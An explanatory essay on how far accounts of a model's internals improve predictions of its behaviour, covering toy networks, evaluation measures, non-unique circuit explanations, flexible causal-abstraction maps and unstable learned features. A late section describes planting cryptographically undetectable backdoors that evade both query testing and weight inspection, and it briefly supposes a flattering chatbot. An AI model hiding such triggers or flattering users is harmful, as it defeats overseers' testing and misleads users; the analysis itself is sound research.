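# How far a more detailed account of an AI model's internals improves predictions of its behaviour

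## What it means to predict a model's behaviour from its internals

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody writes those numbers by hand or knows beforehand what they will do. The usual way to find out is behavioural evaluation, which means giving the model chosen inputs and judging it only by its outputs. The alternative is to build an internal account, which is any description of how the model computes its outputs, from a single line about its goal to a full analysis of its numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes behavioural evaluation as fast and needing few resources, and analysis of the internals as resource-intensive and often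 incomplete.

People make the effort to study a model's internals partly because they hope to predict its behaviour. A test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and models that work quite differently inside can produce the same test results. Someone who knew how a model worked might be able to predict what it would do on other inputs. Researchers can measure whether accounts of the internals improve predictions beyond what tests alone allow, but they first have to define what counts as a prediction.

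### A network small enough to work by hand

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In a worked example from *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, a unit multiplies inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, then adds the products and a constant of 0.5 to get 0.87, which a squashing function called the sigmoid turns into 0.70. A simpler and very common alternative, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

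The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the units produce while processing a particular input.

Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 1 if a light switch is on and 0 if it is off. It has three inner units and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(a + b)
h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
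h3 = ReLU(a)
output = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3
```

Counting the zeros, that makes thirteen weights. There are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour fits in a table.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h3 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one switch is on.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. In this network, a probe for "switch *a* is on" only has to check whether h3 is above one half, and it will always be right. But the weight leading out of h3 is zero, so the output does not depend on h3. Discovering that requires an intervention, which means changing an activation during a run and observing the output. When both switches are on, setting h3 to zero leaves the output at 0, while setting h2 to zero raises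 it from 0 to 2, so h2 was holding the output down. The probe shows that the information is present, but an intervention is needed to show whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for large models, and count probing as mechanistic only when researchers then intervene on what the probe found.

### Running the weights

Anyone who has the switch network's thirteen weights can calculate its output for any input exactly. The same is true in principle of a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, apart from the randomness that is usually added on purpose when it generates words. But this is nearly useless as a way to predict behaviour, because calculating an output from the weights is the same as running the model, and the result doesn't help predict the output for the next input.

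Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers have a complete description of image classifiers and Go programs, in the sense that they have every weight and elementary operation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew felt able to say how a network tells a cat from a dog. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly argues that without some interpretation, the only "algorithm" anyone can name for a trained network is the calculation that runs from input to output. So the interesting accounts are shorter than the weights, or take less computation than running the network, and still correctly predict outputs that nobody has yet observed.

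A network's weights help surprisingly little without the means to run them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, and planted an artificial relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They then pasted the weights into a prompt for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and gave it no tools. It recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. On networks of 3,457 weights, under the same instruction, it found the two-value relationship in one run of three. In the failed runs it could not carry out the numerical sweep it had planned, and instead described the network's slope around one midpoint patient. With a calculator that could run the network, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

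Results were similar for image networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could name the training data of small image classifiers from their complete weights, given as text. Claude answered CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but also for networks trained on pictures of fast food.

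### From a goal to the complete weights

Accounts of a model's internals differ in how much they leave out. The coarsest account of the switch network gives its goal, which is to report whether exactly one switch is on. For a chatbot, an account at this level might name a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. A finer account gives an algorithm, in which the network adds the two inputs and its output rises with the sum until the sum reaches 1, then falls at the same rate. An account of the circuit, the part of the network said to carry out a given behaviour, is finer still. Here the circuit consists of h1 and h2 with their outgoing weights of 1 and −2, while h3 is idle. The complete weights give even more detail.

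All these accounts agree on the four inputs in the table, so the extra detail doesn't improve predictions there. It does help if we replace the switches with dials that can take any value. With one dial at 2 and the other at 0, "exactly one is on" suggests an output of 1, but the network gives 0. With the first dial at 3, the network gives −1. The algorithm predicts both outputs correctly, though it is hardly longer than the goal. The circuit adds a different kind of prediction, about what will happen if someone deletes a unit.

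*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard scheme from cognitive science, devised by the neuroscientist David Marr, to language models. Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level their physical realisation. Circuits and weights both belong to the implementation level. The paper also gives an example of a prediction made from the computational level. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text, so they should be expected to do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. OpenAI's older model GPT-4 showed this effect. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was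 29. The forecast required no examination of the model's internals, but it gave only the direction of the effect, and the percentages came from testing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had drawn a similar division in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which describes three stances a person might take to predict a chess computer's moves. The physical stance means tracing the machine's actual state through the laws of nature, which works in principle but is hopeless in practice. The design stance means following the program and assuming that nothing breaks. The intentional stance means working out the most rational move, given the machine's goals and information. The intentional stance is often the only manageable one, but it fails wherever the design falls short of the best. Goal-level accounts of AI models share this weakness. They are least reliable where the model is badly made, which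 is often where someone most wants a warning. The design stance is also harder to apply to a trained network than to the chess program, because programmers wrote the chess program's design, whereas researchers have to recover a network's design from its weights, if it has one.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short account of a system always exists. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that still matters. If language models are more like Go, no short account will reproduce everything they do. This is a strong argument against complete accounts but a much weaker one against partial accounts, because predicting one behaviour requires far less than reproducing the whole system. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a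 rough model of how the brain controls eye movements might help to predict those movements.

### Four things one may want to predict

Predicting a model's behaviour means predicting its output, whether or not that output is correct. If a model is going to answer that seven times eight is 54, the correct prediction is 54. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call a model's fit to the data "predictive accuracy" and an interpretation's fit to the model "descriptive accuracy". Forecasting a model's behaviour tests descriptive accuracy, even though it involves prediction.

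"Predicting the model" covers several different tasks. The easiest is predicting its average score over some population of inputs. If someone flips both switches at random, the switch network's average output is one half. A person who had the rule backwards, and thought the output was 1 when the switches matched, would also predict one half. Predicting an average correctly is therefore weak evidence for an account.

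Predicting the answer to one new input is harder, and would expose the backwards rule at once. New inputs are familiar if they come from the same distribution as the inputs used to build the account, and shifted if they differ from those inputs systematically. An account that is perfect on familiar inputs can be wrong on shifted ones, as with the dials.

Knowing the algorithm also helps in predicting how often a rare output will occur. Suppose each dial takes a random value from the standard normal distribution. The output falls below −5 only when the two values add up to more than 7, which happens about four times in ten million. A million random runs would probably not include a single case, but someone who knows the algorithm can look up the probability in a table of the normal distribution.

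An account can also avoid mistakes by being vague. "The output depends on the switches" will never be wrong, for example, because it rules out almost nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses "precision" for how tightly an explanation constrains what one should expect to see. It also distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data at hand from how well it predicts data that nobody had when it was devised.

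### Measures

Predictions of single answers are usually judged by held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on inputs that the predictor has not seen answered. *Pando*, a benchmark for interpretability tools (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), uses 100 inputs per model, reveals the model's yes-or-no answers to ten, and scores predictions on the other 90. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often each answer occurs. The rules in *Pando* give each answer between 40% and 60% of the time, so always guessing the more common one would score between 50% and 60%.

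Many tools produce a score instead of a verdict, such as a probe's estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong. For these, researchers report the AUC-ROC (also written AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two wrong answers, the positive cases here, score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUC is about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

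A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Barez and colleagues cite a probe with an AUC above 0.99 at detecting when a planted trigger had switched a language model into harmful behaviour. A detector of about that quality might catch 99% of bad cases and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. Given a million inputs, 100 of them bad, it would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

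Estimates of an average are scored by mean squared error, the average squared gap between estimate and truth. The standard method is sampling, which means running the model on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the outputs. If single outputs have variance σ², the average of *N* independent runs has variance σ²/*N*, and its typical error is the square root of that, σ/√*N*. For the switch network with random switches, σ is 0.5, so 100 runs give a typical error of 0.05. Each further decimal place takes 100 times as many runs, so reducing the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 runs.

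An estimate deduced from the weights may need no runs of the network, but deducing it still takes computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods by their mean squared error for a given number of arithmetic operations. For the networks it studies, whose outputs have a variance of around 1, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run through a network *n* units wide takes on the order of *n*² operations, so a more efficient method must reach the same error in fewer than about *n*²/ε² operations.

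### What makes a comparison fair

Measuring what an internal account adds means comparing predictions made with it against the best predictions someone could make without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores a tool by its "uplift", the improvement it gives a predictor over a baseline predictor that lacks the tool. Uplift overstates what the tool adds if the baseline is weaker than it could be.

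Both sides need the same queries. In *Pando* every predictor sees the same ten inputs and answers, and the same pair of language models turns them into a rule and applies it. Only the output of the interpretability tool differs. Zhong and colleagues are also careful about a cheaper source of information, the model's own explanation of its answers. If simply asking the model would have revealed the rule, a tool that reveals it has added nothing. They prove a limit on what a tool can add for the best possible predictor:

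gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · *I*)

Here *I* is the information, in natural units (nats), that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer beyond what the queries, the explanation and the new input already provide. If *I* is zero, so is the gain. The limit is loose, since 0.005 nats would permit a gain of five percentage points. It also doesn't account for the effort needed to use the information. The complete weights carry all the available information about the next answer, but as Liu and Yang found, a predictor that cannot run them may get little out of them.

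That is why the two sides also need the same computation. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra their calculator in two versions, one that held the weights and one that only returned the network's predictions. The version without the weights did just as well, cell by cell. If they had compared weights plus calculator with a bare prompt, they would have credited the weights with an improvement that came from the calculator. Their networks were small and smooth, with at most 20 inputs, so an investigator could learn nearly everything about them by querying them enough times. No one can cover the possible inputs of a large language model that way, so the result may not apply to such models.

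Prior knowledge is the easiest of the three to overlook. Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, and a simple search program found roughly the right group in under a second from the network's predictions alone. But, as they point out, they wrote the program knowing what form the error would take, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to design its own search. *Pando* includes a baseline with a similar advantage. It is built on the knowledge that the hidden rule is a decision tree, and it takes a vote among trees that fit the ten answers. A tool may beat uninformed guessing and still lose to that baseline. In that case, the useful knowledge was the form of the rule, which did not require examining the model's internals.

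## Why several internal accounts can fit the same outputs

Many different computations can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone cannot identify the one a model uses. How much this matters for prediction depends on where the competing accounts disagree. Some accounts agree on the tested inputs but differ on untested ones. Others agree on every input the model could receive, but may still predict different outputs after someone intervenes on the model's activations or trains it further. If the model stays unchanged, picking the right account improves predictions only where the candidates disagree about untested inputs. The switch network, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two switches is on, is small enough to show each kind of disagreement.

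### Networks that agree on every input

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If h1 and h2 trade places and each keeps its own weights, the output is still the sum of the same terms. Three inner units have six possible orders, and a layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion. Each order gives a different list of weights, but the network computes the same function with any of them.

ReLU units can also be larger or smaller without any effect on the output. For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*c·x*) = *c*·ReLU(*x*), because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. So someone could multiply everything that goes into h2 by 10 and divide the weight that leads out of it by 10:

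```
h2' = ReLU(10a + 10b − 10)
output = h1 − 0.2·h2'
```

With both switches on, h2' is 10 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as before. Any positive *c* works, so infinitely many networks behave identically. The weights into h3 can also take any values, because the weight out of h3 is zero.

Two networks with different weights can produce the same outputs, so knowing which one is running does not help predict those outputs. Their weights can look unrelated when someone compares them position by position.

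### Accounts that disagree about untested inputs

A different network also reports whether exactly one switch is on:

```
output = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)
```

The new network computes the size of the difference between its two inputs. It matches the original on all four switch settings, but the two networks can give different outputs if dials replace the switches. If one dial is at 2 and the other at 0, the original gives 0 and the new network gives 2. If both dials are at one half, the original gives 1 and the new network gives 0.

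These networks give the same results on the four tests, but their weights determine what each would do at every dial position. One more test would also distinguish them, if the tester had both candidates in mind and thought to turn a dial. An internal account is therefore most useful when the inputs that would separate the candidates are hard to think of or produce. This problem occurs in trained networks, which can have equal test scores and still follow different rules.

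### Differences that appear only when the model changes

Suppose someone replaces h2 with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of −1 where the original had −2. The output stays the same at every dial position. But with both switches on, deleting one copy raises the output from 0 to 1, whereas deleting the original h2 raised it to 2. Predictions based on one restraining unit therefore match those based on two for ordinary use, but differ when a unit is damaged.

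Further training can likewise make networks with identical outputs behave differently. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes an outgoing weight in proportion to the activation that feeds it. The activation of h2' is ten times that of h2, so one training step on the same example changes its outgoing weight ten times as much. The larger activation then multiplies that change by ten again, so the step changes the output a hundred times as much through that weight. After the step, the two networks will usually give different outputs.

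These differences matter a good deal for editing the model, removing a part of it or continuing its training, but not for predicting how the current model will answer.

### One behaviour, many goals

The coarsest accounts, those that give a model's goal, have a version of this problem that no amount of testing removes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They divide the agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They write about people, but the mathematics does not depend on the agent being human.

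Take an agent that always chooses tea over coffee. Perhaps it likes tea and is good at getting what it likes. Perhaps it hates tea and is perfectly perverse, always choosing what it likes least. Or perhaps it has no preferences and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce tea. The perverse planner, −*p*, does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite, so reversing both signs changes nothing:

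(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The indifferent planner returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives, including one that is zero everywhere. Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero fits any behaviour, even that of a perfect maximiser, because it makes every action equally good. An observer who can design the agent's tasks can resolve that ambiguity if the agent is fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so observing more tasks would reveal nothing new and could not resolve their problem.

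An observer who knows the whole policy can predict the agent perfectly, whichever goal they attribute to it. All three accounts predict tea. They differ on what would happen if someone repaired the agent's planning, since the perverse agent would switch to coffee. They also imply different ways to help it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have achieved) is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the observations.

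In practice nobody knows an AI model's complete policy, so accounts of a chatbot's goals can also disagree about untested inputs. Suppose a chatbot has praised every essay it has seen. If it competently pursues the goal of pleasing users, it should turn harsh for a user who obviously enjoys harsh criticism, whereas if it has a fixed habit of praising essays, it should keep praising. The goal of pleasing users gives no prediction without an assumption about how competently the chatbot pursues it.

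### Whether simplicity can choose the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not help to choose among those that fit the same outputs. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Any pair that fits the policy also generates it in one simple step, by applying *p* to *R*, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Adding a few more symbols to the policy produces the indifferent pair, in which the planner is "follow π" and the reward is zero. A few symbols also produce a pair with a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in that pair gives another. The complexity of each of these pairs is within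 a small constant of the minimum. Adding only two minus signs also turns the sensible pair, whatever it is, into a pair with the opposite goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a single character encodes the correct pair. They exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations above are short to write.

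Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would accept as a fair description of a human is much more complex than the minimum. It would have to describe human biases in numerical detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, a question on which cultures differ and individuals change their minds. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they call the claim a conjecture.

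Critics have focused on the conjecture. They object that the same construction would defeat appeals to simplicity in physics, where one could always write "laws" that just list every event. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless to physicists. They add that a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If an agent works by planning towards a reward, the shortest program for its behaviour may include that reward, and the degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, will be slightly longer.

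These objections weaken the claim that a sensible pair must lie far from the minimum. They are less effective against the problem of reversed signs, because the margin there is only a few symbols and a different choice of language can reverse it. The comparison with physics also depends on the agent containing a planner and a reward as separate parts, and a trained network may contain neither.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length does not lower the indifferent pair's ranking, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of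 these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what somebody else wants.

Examining an agent's algorithm can also help identify its reward. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she is playing for money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she is trying to lose.

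Knowing the algorithm also lets us predict what Alice would do in the next hand. With weak cards against a confident Bob, she would fold if she were seeking money and call if she were trying to flatter him. We could not have worked out which from her single call. But the inference works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of her chance of winning, and the quantities in a trained network have no labels.

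### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for such work lead to a single answer. They trained a network with two layers of three inner units each on XOR, the same task as the switch network. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate circuit instead of searching for a good one.

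Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a part of the network that performs the task and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and counted it as perfect if it still got every answer right. They then went through each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations.

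In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network. They then copy an internal value from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A mapping from algorithm to network is perfect if the prediction is correct every time.

Using the circuit-first approach, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the network, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They tried only two candidate algorithms on this network in the algorithm-first approach. Both fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting any that a broader mapping already covered. Most of these explanations conflicted, which the researchers define as proposing different algorithms or putting the same algorithm in different places.

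Some of the conflicts are smaller than the totals suggest. In a second network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them fitted. One amounts to "at least one, and not both" and another to "neither both nor none". These two use the same pairs of units, with the labels for true and false swapped. Other mappings differ in substance, because they place "at least one" in different units and so imply different results if someone deletes one of those units.

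Further experiments varied the network and its training. In these experiments, the circuit-first search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so its totals are lower bounds.

| What changed | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Units per inner layer, from 2 to 5 | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Number of gates learned at once, from 1 to 6 | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change |
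| Random noise added to the training inputs | Circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6 on average; interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Training continued to a lower error | Fewer at the loosest setting, little change after that | Slightly fewer algorithms at the strictest settings |
| Some inputs more common than others in training | More circuits and more interpretations in total, but fewer per circuit | No significant change |

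Among networks of varying size, under 2% had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Several explanations fitted even untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance.

The drop as the number of tasks grew is the most hopeful of these results for people who study large models. A network that has to do several tasks has less spare capacity, so fewer accounts may fit it. But this is only weak grounds for hope, because the drop stopped at four tasks and the rise with network size was very large. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. None of these experiments used a language model, where the same exhaustive search is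 impossible.

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that it doesn't matter if several accounts fit the same outputs. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is adequate if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps someone control it, and more than one explanation can do that. Physicists see no need to discard either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, though the two posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

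The pragmatic view is right about predicting the XOR network in normal use. The task has four inputs and every explanation on the list gets all four right, so identifying the true one would not improve any prediction. For a large model, asking only that an explanation "predicts the model's behaviour" may not be enough, because the explanations on such a list may disagree about untested inputs. Any advantage over behavioural testing then depends on choosing well among them.

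Researchers have already faced such a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two published analyses of the same model on the same algorithmic task, both apparently valid, that propose mutually inconsistent mechanisms. They suggest criteria for deciding between explanations, and give the most weight to simplicity, to success on new data, and to a property they call being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would improve its score on

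log(accuracy) − complexity

This penalises explanations that avoid refutation by adding exceptions. Simplicity is harder to define, since it can be measured by the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can single out one explanation. It never did so in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should reject an entirely different account because it uses one more unit.

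### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Another weak point of the algorithm-first strategy is the translation between the network and the algorithm. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable in particular units. In larger networks a variable is often spread over many units, so researchers first map the activations to new coordinates and look for the variable there. Most use linear maps, which in effect rotate the coordinates. But causal abstraction, the formal definition of a match between algorithm and network, does not require the map to be linear.

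Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction the definition is nearly empty. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer's activations still identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
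- The steps of the algorithm can be laid out in order across the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for common networks, but acknowledge that the second or third fails in some settings. The result holds because the map itself can perform the computation that the algorithm is supposed to describe. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, calculate any variable in the algorithm and store it in a separate coordinate. After the intervention, the map can produce activations that lead the rest of the network to the required output, since such activations exist by assumption. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

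A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained some maps. In one task, a model had to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The networks were language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, had learned the task.

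Flexible, non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, including those that could not do the task. They gave a perfect match even for untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to get the answers right around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave a near-perfect match at every step before that. Linear maps matched well only once the model had learned the task.

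In a second task, small networks received two pairs of inputs and had to detect when both pairs were equal or both were unequal. Linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers and poorly in the third, which seemed to show where the networks kept their intermediate results. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so they did not point to any particular layer. They also scored above 80% on untrained networks.

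The untrained networks are the most serious problem for predicting a model's behaviour from an account of its internals. The algorithm answers "Juana", but without interventions the network cannot identify the answer. An account can therefore score perfectly on interventions and still be useless for predicting what the network does without them.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, but researchers disagree about how well justified the restriction is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. They also found that linear maps occasionally scored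 higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

Researchers could instead allow complex maps but penalise complexity, so that a match counts for more if a simple map achieves it. But it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. People who train probes have argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it, because a powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations.

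A third proposal, and the one most relevant to prediction, is to test the map on new inputs. The maps for the sentence task did well on new sentences made from the same names, but the match collapsed when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another.

### Learned features that change with the random seed

Much work on large language models starts from features learned by another network, usually a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each entry, or feature, by looking at the inputs on which it is active. Anything arbitrary about the dictionary therefore carries over to an account of the model based on these features.

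A good deal of a feature dictionary is arbitrary, because its training starts from random numbers. Barez and colleagues report that different random starting points, or seeds, can give substantially different dictionaries for the same model and data, and that these often have fewer than half of their features in common. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, as do broad groups of related features, while rare and context-specific features vary a lot. This is unfortunate for prediction, because ordinary tests are most likely to miss rare behaviour.

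The cause is partly geometric. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activations are (2, 1). The activations equal twice the first direction plus the second, but also the first plus the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two entries, but they contain different features. If a dictionary's directions are close to perpendicular, the answer is provably unique, apart from the order and scale of the entries. Barez and colleagues think substantial overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in large language models.

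Features can also be less reliable than their labels suggest. A feature for words that begin with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Someone who relied on the label would wrongly predict that the first feature activates. Enlarging the dictionary of features can also split a feature for "bank" into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

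Researchers can train the dictionary with several random seeds and keep the features that recur, though this takes more computing. More drastically, they can retrain the language model together with its dictionary and force the directions to be perpendicular, which made the features recoverable in 2026 work that Barez and colleagues cite. But those features describe the retrained model, which differs somewhat from the one researchers wanted to predict. More generally, Barez and colleagues advise treating a set of features as one valid approximation among several, and checking that removing a feature from the model also removes the concept it supposedly stands for.

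### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The ambiguity in all these cases is accidental, but someone who trains a model can also create it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a customer and hides a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the contractor can change the classifier's answer by altering any input very slightly. The accounts "honest classifier" and "classifier with a backdoor" then predict the same outputs for everything the customer will ever test, but different outputs for the inputs the contractor can alter with the key.

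They prove that any classifier can be given a backdoor such that no efficient tester who can only query the model can find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. In outline, the backdoored network checks whether an input carries a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. This is equivalent to assuming that there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

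Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of network, the customer can also fail to find the signature check by inspecting the weights. In their main example, the first layer has randomly drawn weights and training adjusts only the later layers. The contractor draws the first layer's weights from a distribution with a hidden structure. No efficient inspector can distinguish them from ordinary random weights, even with the complete network and the training data. This proof needs the stronger assumption that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

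Nobody has proved either assumption. The lattice assumption implies that one-way functions exist, which would in turn imply that P ≠ NP, still an open problem. Still, cryptographers rely on closely related lattice assumptions, including in the encryption standard that the US standards agency NIST issued in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. A fast algorithm for the lattice problems would invalidate the result about inspecting weights. The result about queries would still hold as long as one-way functions could be built on some other basis.

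The theorem about weights applies to a narrow family of networks that excludes large language models, whose weights are all trained. It also concerns a deliberate adversary and does not cover flaws that arise in ordinary training.

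## How well behaviour alone predicts further behaviour

Test results cannot show which computation a model uses, but predicting whether it will get the next question right may not require knowing that. A model's average test score predicts this poorly because it gives every question the same chance of success. Better methods take into account what the question demands, or involve asking the model more questions. An account of the model's internals is worth the effort only if it predicts better than these methods.

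### Ability profiles

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, solves 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 13.3% of those in the hard part of OlymMATH, which draws on mathematical olympiads. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such gaps by placing questions and models on the same scales.

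OpenAI's GPT-4o first rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two record how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. As a rule of thumb, each level up cuts the number of people who could answer to a tenth, so about one person in a thousand could manage a question at level 4. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people.

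The next step is to run a model on the questions and find its success rate at each level of each scale. A chemistry question may be hard because of the arithmetic in it, so for each level of a scale Zhou and colleagues count only questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which in its standard form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − θ)))

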